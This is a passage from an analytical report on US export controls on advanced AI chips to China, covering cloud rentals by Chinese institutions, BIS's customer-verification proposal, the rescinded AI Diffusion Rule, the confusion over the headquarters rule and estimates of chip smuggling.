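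Their main case is Hunyuan-Large, which was among the best openly available language models when Tencent released it in November 2024. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s. The published code shows some of the methods. Like DeepSeek-V3, the model sends each piece of text to only some of its sub-networks. Tencent also used a compact 16-bit number format and divided the model and its training data structures among many chips so that no single chip had to hold everything. Chips in different servers could read each other's memory directly.

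The researchers also tested whether they could identify the chips Tencent had used from the code alone. They could narrow them down only to Nvidia's data center chips from the A100 generation onward, so the case depends on Tencent's own account. The company had little obvious reason to mislead anyone, since it had openly named the restricted A100 in documentation for another model that year.

Hunyuan-Large shows that a capable developer can train a good model on H20s, but it leaves open whether the limits held Tencent back, because the researchers do not compare the run with one on better chips. To match the raw computing power of one H100, a developer needs almost seven H20s, along with the servers and electricity to run them. Software that saves computing also works on H100s, so American developers can use the same methods and keep their advantage in hardware. The redesigned chips have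 also fallen further behind the originals. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, while the H20's TPP is 85 percent lower than the H100's.

For training, the 2023 limits did much of what BIS intended. They restricted the running of finished models much less, because BIS based them on computing power and memory was often the bottleneck. Critics are also right that BIS was slow. It took a year to act on the A800, and about 17 months passed between the headquarters rule and the license requirement for the H20. Buyers kept the $4.6 billion worth of H20s that Nvidia sold in the last quarter before that requirement stopped shipments.

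In the October 2023 rule, BIS itself looked for something better than a performance limit. It asked for designs that would stop a chip from being used in very large training runs, and suggested that it could exempt such chips from 3A090. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely among themselves but could send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second beyond the group. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. Secret keys sealed inside each chip would let it recognize the others in its group. BIS asked what the work would cost, how long it would take and whether users could defeat the restriction, but did not claim that anyone could build such a chip yet.

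### The April 2024 clarifications

A Chinese company that rented chips abroad could use an H100 instead of an H20. The April 2024 update did not change this. In *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) highlights two points. If a chip requires advance notice to BIS, so does a computer that contains it. An exporter also needs a license for the first shipment of parts that will end up in Chinese-made chipmaking equipment, even if the parts first go to another country for assembly.

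BIS wrote the April 2024 rule to answer companies' questions about the October texts, and both clarifications concern goods that cross a border. The rule did not address the older and larger question of whether access to a computer can be an export. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024), published that September, reviewed the rules of October 2022, October 2023 and April 2024 and concluded that cloud computing still limited their effectiveness. It cited a Wall Street Journal report on brokers who sold access to computing power overseas and offered customers considerable anonymity.

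### Why BIS asked about the cloud instead of regulating it

BIS knew about the gap. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. The commenter also pointed out that the controls on US persons covered help for chip factories but not for supercomputing, and asked how BIS now read its letters of 2009 and 2011. BIS answered that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response.

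BIS asked for advice on what rules might be needed for customers who use cloud services to develop large dual-use AI models. It also asked how a provider could recognize such a customer and how to limit the disruption to providers' business. The request left out customers who only run finished models.

Heim and Egan (2023) sent BIS a detailed answer that December, titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and Egan was a student at Harvard. They argued that the government can control a rented chip more precisely than a sold one. After a sale, the government has little control over who uses the chip or for what. A cloud provider can check its customers' identities, see from billing records how much computing each one uses, and cut a customer off at any time.

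For this reason they opposed a ban on Chinese customers. They proposed customer checks for anyone whose use approached 10^26 operations, a threshold President Biden had set in an executive order that October. Providers would also have to identify the people who ultimately owned each customer, to make shell companies less useful. American providers would have to refuse to provide organizations on the Entity List with computing above the threshold. If a serious danger appeared later, the government could quickly extend the restriction to other customers.

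A training run of that size would be hard for a cloud provider to miss. Heim and Egan calculated that it would occupy about 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. The provider could look at the number of chip-hours, the kind of cluster the customer ordered and the pattern of traffic between the chips, without needing to read the customer's code or data. Training keeps the links between chips constantly busy, while a model that serves the public steadily sends answers to many different addresses.

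The threshold was also the proposal's main weakness. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion words and word fragments, with 37 billion weights active for each one. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each word or fragment, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 3 percent of the threshold. A Chinese developer could therefore have trained a leading model on rented chips without triggering a check. Heim and Egan expected the government to revise the threshold, and they wanted providers to report twice a year how much computing customers in each region were using below it. These reports would have shown growth in Chinese use but would not have stopped it. Heim and Egan also suggested a way for providers to find out whether a customer was splitting its work among several of them.

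Being able to cut off a customer is also less useful for controlling training than for controlling the running of a model, because the customer can download the weights after a training run and the provider cannot take them back.

Any such scheme needed a legal basis, and BIS's power over US persons was only an arguable one. Some commenters on the 2022 rule had argued that restrictions on services traditionally come from the Treasury Department under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president broad economic powers in a declared emergency. BIS replied that its own rules on helping with weapons programs dated from the early 1990s. That was a fair defense of its controls on chip factories, but it did not establish that BIS could regulate ordinary cloud rentals. The executive order based the customer checks on IEEPA, not ECRA.

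According to Brookings, a 2023 House bill, H.R. 4683, would have required the Commerce Department to stop US persons and US subsidiaries from supporting remote use of 3A090 and 4A090 chips by any entity "located in" China or Macau. The bill was still in committee in September 2024. Its wording would also have repeated a mistake BIS had just corrected for hardware, because a Chinese company could have rented the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

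Heim and Egan shared CNAS's worry that a ban that applied only to American providers would send customers to foreign ones, and they added that it would encourage China to build its own industry. American providers might also transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape the restrictions. The United States would then lose both the business and the ability to see what customers were doing.

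Brookings also warned that universities might have to scale back their research if controls on the cloud counted a foreign student's access as a "deemed export." Foreign nationals make up 74 percent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering in the United States and 72 percent in computer and information sciences, according to 2021 figures it cites, and many of those who work on AI use cloud services. This is a reasonable warning about a badly drafted rule, but a weaker argument against controlling the cloud at all. BIS had exempted deemed exports from its chip controls and could do the same for rented chips. H.R. 4683 concerned entities located in China and Macau, so it would not have applied to a student in California.

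## 2024: Chinese state institutions rent American chips

While BIS was still asking for advice on cloud services, Chinese universities and state institutes were publicly seeking to rent American chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents posted on open Chinese databases in the year before August 2024 and found that at least 11 organizations had sought restricted American technology through the cloud. Some wanted Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, and others wanted to use AI models that the developers do not offer in China. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a reprint of the main Reuters article, reports that four of the 11 named Amazon Web Services (AWS) but dealt with Chinese intermediaries rather than AWS itself.

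In the table, Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, and a token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. A dash means Reuters gives no figure or name.

| Buyer | What it wanted | Price (yuan) | Supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with A100s and H100s | 200,000 | Yunda Technology | bought |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software | bought, but AWS denies that it used restricted chips |
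| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | overseas AWS account, to use Anthropic's Claude 3 model | 600,000 | – | bought |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its own language model | 184,000 | – | lab says it did not buy |
| Sichuan University | 40 million Azure OpenAI tokens | – | Xuedong Technology | supplier chosen |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Azure OpenAI accounts | – | – | unknown |
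| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | – | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | supplier chosen |
| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | one server with eight A100s for four months | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing | bought |
| Tsinghua University | at least ten servers with eight A100s each | almost 500,000 | Beijing Parallel Technology | supplier chosen |
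| China Coal Research Institute | four servers with A100s | – | – | unknown |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | three-year cloud account with A100s | – | Inner Mongolia Tongfang | supplier chosen |

### What the tenders show

Reuters describes all 11 buyers as state-linked, but it reports a specific military connection for only one. In May 2024 the Commerce Department put USTC on the Entity List for acquiring American quantum computing technology that could help China's military, and for involvement in the country's nuclear program. SUSTech's mechanical and energy engineering department had been on a milder US warning list since 2022, but a different department, computer science, rented the server.

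The other buyers include a state-owned car maker, a vocational college and the operator of China's largest academic database. The electronic design automation (EDA) center helps Chinese companies design chips for mass production, so it was buying American AI for an industry that the United States was trying to hold back. Zhejiang Lab turned to AWS because Alibaba could not supply enough computing power for its model.

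Eight of the 11 had paid or chosen a supplier. But tenders don't record how buyers used what they bought, and none of those Reuters describes shows a job running on a restricted chip. The Fujian college paid 85,000 yuan, or about $11,900, in its tender for 4,000 A100s. Eight A100s cost $10 an hour around that time, so the money would have rented the full cluster for less than two and a half hours. AWS told Reuters that nearly all of the tender paid for skills training and that the small cloud portion "did not use any of the restricted AI chips."

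It is also unclear where most of the machines were. The Carnegie Endowment places the 11 buyers' cloud services in third countries, but Reuters does not say this. The chips in the five A100 tenders that did not name AWS may well have been in China. SUSTech paid about $9.50 an hour for its eight A100s, close to what AI-Galaxy had charged in Shanghai, and a company called Hefei Advanced Computing Center presumably has machines in Hefei. If the chips were in China, these cases resemble iFlytek's and are not evidence of renting abroad.

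Shenzhen University is the clearest case of a Chinese institution renting restricted chips, because its document names both an American provider, AWS, and the H100. AWS could not have sent H100s to China without a license, so the machines were almost certainly outside China.

Most of the sums were small. The five purchases with a stated price and either a supplier or a recorded payment total about 1.6 million yuan ($220,000), whereas Tencent's later deal with a Japanese cloud provider was worth $1.2 billion. The exception is USTC, which asked for 4,000 A100s. At SUSTech's rate, these would have cost about $3.4 million a month, and they would have had roughly 60 percent of the raw computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. The tenders are better evidence of how ordinary renting had become than of how much computing power China gained from it. They also leave out private companies,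 which have no general duty to publish what they buy.

AWS said that it complied with all applicable US laws, and Reuters agreed that access through the cloud did not violate them. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude in China, including through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. But the president of AWS Greater China, Chu Ruisong, had promoted Claude 3 on Bedrock at a Shanghai conference in May, and Amazon's Chinese-language posts named a Chinese gaming company as a Claude customer. After Reuters asked about this, Amazon added notes to dozens of posts saying that some services were not available in its China cloud regions, and deleted several other posts.

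Anthropic told Reuters that a Chinese company's subsidiary could use Claude if the subsidiary was in a supported country. Anthropic's own terms therefore had the same gap for subsidiaries as the October 2022 chip rule. OpenAI said it did not support its own services in China and that Azure OpenAI followed Microsoft's policies. Microsoft did not respond. The Commerce Department said it was working with Congress, where a bill on remote access had been pending since April.

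### From tender to training run

Shenzhen University did not say what its project was. If it used the account to train a model, the rental would have gone roughly as follows.

AWS did not need an export license to install the chips in Virginia, because that was domestic use. It could also ship them to Singapore without one, because Singapore was not a restricted destination and AWS has an American parent. The headquarters rule applies to the company that receives the chips, which was AWS.

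The university then published its tender and chose Yunda, which supplied an AWS account. The account gave the university the right to use a service but did not transfer any chips to it. The university could log in with publicly available software and upload its code and data to the provider's machines.

The chips stayed in their racks during training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated such use as a service since 2009, so it required no license, although it could be argued that renting chips in Singapore to a new user was an in-country transfer. After training, the university could download the model weights. If the chips were in Virginia, the download took the weights out of the United States, but BIS had no control specifically for model weights until January 2025.

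The existing bans on particular users and uses would have done little to stop these rentals. The Entity List and the rule on military end use, like the chip controls, apply only when an item is exported or transferred. USTC's supplier won the contract in April 2024, a month before USTC was added to the Entity List. Even after that, a provider would have needed a license only for something it sent to USTC, such as controlled software.

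The controls on US persons could apply to the rental itself because AWS is an American company. AWS would have needed a license if it knew that the computing would help a weapons program or China's military intelligence services. An American provider that rented to USTC after May 2024 would have struggled to claim it didn't know about the university's nuclear work, which the US government had just made public. But Reuters could not identify the provider behind the USTC contract, and these controls would not apply to a Chinese provider because it is not a US person.

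The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later warned companies not to rely too heavily on the 2009 letter. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) says companies may need a license to supply chips to a cloud provider, to transfer chips the provider already has, or to support AI training as a US person. This applies only if the training is for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country and the supplier knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS added that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thought the statement might let BIS treat a provider as knowing about a violation merely because it had Chinese customers. But the warning did not cover ordinary commercial or academic training, which most of the tenders seem to involve.

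### What a cloud provider can see

These bans depend on the provider's knowledge, and a provider knows much more about how a customer uses its machines than about why. It knows who pays, which internet addresses the customer connects from, which chips the customer uses and for how long. From the last two it can work out the most computing that a customer could have done:

number of chips × peak speed × time

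At 312 trillion operations a second each, USTC's 4,000 A100s could perform at most about 1.1 × 10^23 operations a day, or 3.2 × 10^24 in 30 days, almost exactly what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed, the same training would take about 11 weeks. SUSTech's single server could perform at most 2.6 × 10^22 operations in its four months, less than 1 percent of DeepSeek-V3's total. A provider can therefore tell a large training run from a class exercise without reading the customer's files. Heim and Egan pointed out that traffic between the chips also helps to show whether the customer is training a model or serving one to the public.

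It is harder for a provider to see what a customer is using the chips for. An IaaS customer chooses its own operating system and programs. A provider that owns the hardware has some technical means of inspecting what is running, but customers expect it not to read their data, and encryption can limit what it finds. An airflow simulation may also produce much the same traffic whether the customer is designing a car or a missile. Providers can see more of what customers do on services such as Bedrock and Azure OpenAI, because each request passes through software that the provider runs.

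AWS said which chips the Fujian college had not used. To do so, it presumably had to match a Chinese tender to a reseller's account and look up the account's usage. It could do this after a journalist had supplied the college's name, but finding the name without that help is harder.

A reseller makes that difficult. If Yunda opened the account, AWS would have seen Yunda's name, email address and payments. A search for Yunda on the Entity List would have found nothing, even if Yunda's customer, the university, had been listed. Checking who owned Yunda would not have helped either, because a customer need not own any part of its reseller. The user's IP address might reveal a campus in Shenzhen, but the user can hide it by connecting through a server elsewhere.

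A shell company works in a similar way, except that the real user controls it. An employee or business partner can register the company in Singapore, open an account and give the user the login. In 2023, a Chinese cloud executive described customers who used such companies. The user can also split its work among several shells so that no account looks large, but this is awkward for a single big training run because all the chips have to exchange data quickly.

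### The January 2024 proposal to identify customers

Seven months before the Reuters investigation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed a rule that addressed some of these problems. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The rule grew out of concern about hackers who rented American servers for an attack and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. President Trump ordered identity checks for this reason in January 2021, and President Biden added the reports on AI training in October 2023. Both orders relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers law, so BIS did not have to show that renting a computer was an export.

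Each provider would have had to collect a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was foreign, the provider would also have had to verify the identities of the customer and its "beneficial owners," meaning any individual who held at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Under the ownership test alone, five partners with 20 percent each would not have counted as beneficial owners. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and tell BIS every year how often they had failed to verify someone.

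The proposal would also have required foreign resellers such as Yunda to check their customers' identities to the same standard. An American provider with evidence that a reseller had not done so would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Resellers are the right place for a check because they know who their customers are. But BIS would have depended on a company in China to report honestly on a Chinese state university, and the main penalty for lying would have been losing its American account.

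A provider had 15 days to report a foreign customer's AI training run once it knew that the run could produce a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report had to name the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of operations, and give the dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model's weights. Violations could bring civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and deliberate violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

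BIS postponed deciding how large a model had to be before it was reportable. If it had adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order, none of the 11 buyers would have come close to reaching it. USTC's 4,000 A100s would have needed more than six years, even running nonstop at 40 percent of peak speed. The rule also did not bar providers from serving Chinese customers they had identified. The Commerce Secretary could restrict accounts from a particular country or person, but only over malicious cyber activity. BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers after commenters argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order. A customer could therefore have avoided the checks by signing with a provider's subsidiary in Singapore.

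Industry objected anyway. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, saw "fatal flaws" in the proposal and warned that it would harm users' privacy. ITIF, a Washington think tank, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but predicted that the measures would be ineffective. According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, others argued that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the paperwork. Some wanted BIS to narrow the rule, and others wanted it to drop the disclosure requirements altogether.

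BIS had expected the cost to be modest, estimating that each check would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, and that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed one. The upper figure looks far too low for AWS, which has nearly a third of the world market. But providers normally ask for an email address and a means of payment already, so much of the burden would have come from verifying owners and supervising resellers. Lost business is a more serious worry, because the checks would have applied equally to customers in Germany and China.

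The proposal has not advanced since. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the comment period closed on April 29, 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI legislation, still described it as not enacted in a summary based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its instruction to require reports on AI training. When BIS acted on rented chips in November 2026, it returned to controlling the hardware. The new rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

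## 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most powerful AI chips, those classified under 3A090.a, to any country. Until then, a cloud provider in Malaysia with no Chinese parent company could buy any number of H100s without a license and rent them to anyone.

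BIS reasoned that training a leading AI model requires a very large cluster of chips, so if it could decide where companies built large clusters, it could influence who trained such models. It gave exporters until May 15, 2025 to comply with the rule.

### Country groups and caps

The rule's restrictions depended on where a buyer and its parent company were based. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could go on importing chips without a license if their parent was also in one of these places or in the United States. They only had to sign a certificate about how they would use the chips. BIS would still normally refuse licenses for China and the other D:5 countries. Every other country, including Poland and Malaysia, faced a cap on the computing power it could import under ordinary licenses.

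BIS set the caps in TPP. The table converts them into H100s, at about 15,800 each.

| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | one buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | all buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National approval | one company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

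BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. It could double the cap for a government that promised to protect the chips. Small orders were exempt from licensing, and BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer so that a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

A company that wanted more chips could apply to BIS for advance approval as a "validated end user." National approval covered data centers in a single country, and BIS set its limits about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for universal approval, which let them build almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in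 any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

Approved companies had to meet strict security requirements. Their server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. They had to vet their staff, stop relying on Chinese AI chips, and tell BIS twice a year how many controlled chips each site held. An applicant for national approval also had to explain how it could check that the chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested timing the signals between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen would take longer to respond.

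### Which rentals the rule would have allowed

The rule restricted what a provider could later do for its customers by attaching conditions to the shipment of the chips. It did not redefine renting a computer as an export. The conditions applied only to training that used at least 10^26 operations and produced a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not publish the weights. The rule also introduced a license requirement for the weights of such models.

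A Japanese provider that imported chips without a license, for example, would have had to promise in its certificate not to rent them to a company headquartered in China for training a closed model above the threshold unless BIS agreed. The promise covered customers based anywhere outside the allied group, including their subsidiaries in Japan. The supplier would have had to send the certificate to BIS only if the provider was receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s or more.

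A broader condition barred approved companies from training such a model "in whole or in part" for a customer from outside the group, and it also covered all their parent and subsidiary companies. An American cloud company that accepted universal approval would therefore apparently have needed permission for a Chinese customer's training run even in Virginia.

An American provider without this approval had more freedom in the United States, because its chips had never left the country and BIS could not attach a condition to their export. The rule listed a Chinese customer's large training run as a "red flag," a sign that a company must look further. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the model's weights abroad. If so, it had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked being charged with helping the customer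 break the law.

These cloud conditions did not apply to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 percent of that amount, so a Chinese company could have rented chips from a Japanese or American provider to train a model with many times more computation. The rule also expressly let approved companies rent out chips for running finished models. BIS wrote that it would prohibit this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

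The exception for small orders was even looser. The buyer had to promise not to pass the chips on to prohibited users, but its certificate had no clause about cloud services. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could have imported 1,700 H100s in a year and rented them all to a laboratory in Beijing. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips would need about eight weeks to do as much computing as it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

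Providers could also have kept renting out chips they had imported before the rule, because the certificate covered only chips received under the new exception. BIS would at least have had better information about approved companies. Those with national approval would have had to give it a list of their customers twice a year, but this requirement did not apply to companies with universal approval, which would have included the largest American providers.

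The caps might have done more than the cloud conditions to limit Chinese use of offshore chips, because fewer H100s in Malaysia would have meant fewer for anyone to rent. But the caps would have affected every customer in Malaysia, and several companies with national approval could each have built large data centers there on top of the country's cap.

### Objections and withdrawal

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* describes "considerable pushback" from US allies, and the country list explains much of it. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group. Germany and Poland both belong to NATO and the EU's single market, but a company in Germany that could have imported chips freely would have needed a license or another authorization to send them to a data center in Poland. Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore were also outside the group.

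The rule set new limits on American companies' business abroad. A cloud provider with universal approval would have had to plan its data centers around three percentage limits and give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center. BIS expected the rule to add about 800 submissions to its paperwork, a low figure for a worldwide license requirement, because it assumed that most trade would go through the exceptions and approvals. However, these had their own certificate, audit and reporting requirements.

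On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision with similar objections, arguing that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status."

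Despite its title, the announcement did not remove the rule from the EAR. BIS promised a regulation to do that, along with a replacement, but did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime.

### The guidance on training Chinese models

BIS published new guidance on the same day, including the policy statement on AI training for Chinese customers. Under that statement, a company may need a license only if it knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Diffusion Rule would have covered training for any purpose, but only if the training run was very large. The May 2025 statement has no minimum size, but it does not restrict ordinary commercial training.

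The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions, and one of the statement's examples comes close to treating a rental as a regulated transfer. If the user or use of chips that a cloud provider already has changes, that can be an in-country transfer, and the provider may need a license if it knows that the new user will train a model for one of the prohibited purposes. BIS did not say whether a customer who only logs in counts as the new user, so a provider could still argue, based on the 2009 letter, that it had transferred nothing.

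In the same statement, BIS warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List, even if they had not violated any rule, for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if those models "could support" these military uses. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this could punish companies that lacked the required knowledge, or whose work had no other connection to the EAR. For a provider in Singapore, losing access to American chips might be worse than a fine. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes that BIS now referred specifically to foreign cloud providers, while earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only American ones.

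A second document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), tells suppliers what to ask the cloud providers that buy their chips. Under the guidance, it is a red flag if a provider cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. The guidance also suggests that suppliers get a written statement from the provider that it does not rent out advanced chips to train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country.

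Both suggestions go further than the license requirement. A provider that rented H100s to a Chinese shopping website could not truthfully confirm that it had no Chinese users, even though the rental could be legal. The supplier would have to decide whether the red flag indicated a military purpose. A cautious supplier might refuse the sale, while another might accept the provider's explanation and ship the chips.

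BIS advised extra scrutiny of data centers that could supply at least 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could run roughly 8,000 H100s, almost four times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. A site just large enough for DeepSeek's cluster would have been well below the threshold.

These checks were recommendations for suppliers. Unlike the customer checks BIS had proposed in January 2024, they did not require a cloud provider to verify its customers' identities or report their training runs. A provider could not deliberately avoid learning what a customer was doing, but if it asked reasonable questions and received a false answer, it might never have the knowledge that would trigger the license requirement. The announcement described the guidance as covering both the training and the running of Chinese models,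 but the policy statement covers only training.

### How the withdrawal put the headquarters rule in doubt

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule created a problem with the much older headquarters rule, which restricts sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS had put that rule in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, where it covered both the strongest chips (3A090.a) and the weaker ones (3A090.b).

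The Diffusion Rule moved the strongest chips from § 744.23 to a new provision, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which required a license for every destination. Because every foreign buyer now needed a license, BIS no longer needed a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. Chinese ownership still affected the outcome, because officials applied a presumption of denial to those buyers under a different paragraph of § 742.6. The worldwide requirement did not cover the weaker chips, so they stayed in § 744.23.

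When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it also stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. That provision now included the headquarters requirement for the strongest chips, which BIS had not moved back. The table uses the example of a sale to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, a country that was not on BIS's list of restricted destinations.

| Date | Strongest chips (3A090.a) | Weaker chips (3A090.b) |
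|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | license required under § 744.23(a)(3) | license required under § 744.23(a)(3) |
| January 2025 | moved to the worldwide requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) | still under § 744.23(a)(3) |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the worldwide requirement | still under § 744.23(a)(3) |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that it enforces § 742.6 against Chinese-owned buyers | still under § 744.23(a)(3) |

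Under a literal reading of the May 2025 announcement, a supplier needed a license to sell the Malaysian subsidiary a weaker chip, but BIS had apparently promised not to punish it for selling a stronger one without a license. That result is absurd, which is a good reason to doubt that BIS intended it. But BIS had not restored the old text of the EAR, and the law firm Crowell & Moring describes uncertainty among exporters about whether BIS had suspended the older requirement as well. Holland & Knight (2026) thought a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had added to the confusion, although that office cannot force BIS to enforce a rule.

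*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on May 31, 2026, confirms that suppliers still needed a license for the strongest chips if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS argued that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and that it had stopped enforcing only what that rule added. For all other buyers, BIS would still not enforce the worldwide license requirement.

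This is legally sound, because a decision not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it, so § 742.6 had required a license all along. It is less convincing as a description of what BIS told companies in May 2025. BIS criticized the "new requirements" in its announcement, but it instructed officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and did not add a sentence excepting Chinese subsidiaries, which could have prevented the confusion.

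In *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms*, Liu (2026) reports that Beijing criticized the guidance, while lawyers saw it as a clarification rather than a new restriction. If the lawyers are right, a company that had sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a license had broken the rules, even if it had relied on the announcement. The guidance refers such companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

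### What Chinese subsidiaries may have bought

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips sold during the year of uncertainty. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Aaj TV, quotes an unsigned paper that circulated in Washington just before BIS acted and warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened." An unnamed chip industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported. McGuire, the former State Department official who had testified to Congress on the controls, thought Chinese companies had very likely bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, "at scale."

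If the estimate is roughly right, the gap was large. A hundred thousand H100s would have about twice the computing power that the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary country import under licenses in three years, and Blackwell chips are faster. But the figure comes from one person, and the story does not explain how that person arrived at it.

Nvidia's account also makes it harder to accept. A company official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for Nvidia, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the license requirement on it in a separate letter. If so, Nvidia could not lawfully have sold the chips directly to Chinese subsidiaries without a license. But many buyers get Nvidia's chips inside servers from other manufacturers, which may not have received such a letter. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

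The administration seems to have been divided. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried about purchases through overseas subsidiaries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, officials disputed whether there had been a gap. Tech Times says the gap may have lasted 18 months, but BIS's dates give just over 12.

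BIS told genuine data center operators that, "until further notice," the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing the chips they already had. The guidance also did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips for its Malaysian subsidiary could still rent them from a Malaysian-owned provider in the same country.

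## 2023 to 2026: smuggling, front companies and gaps in chip production controls

Restricted hardware also reached China itself, both legally and illegally. Anyone who knowingly ships an H100 to China without a license commits a crime under ECRA and can go to prison for up to 20 years. A middleman who lies to a supplier about where the chips are going also breaks the law. But Chinese companies could legally stockpile advanced memory before BIS restricted it, and most of China's chip factories could keep buying foreign machines.

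### Estimates of smuggling

Smugglers leave few records, so estimates of their trade vary widely. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The median is almost 70 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

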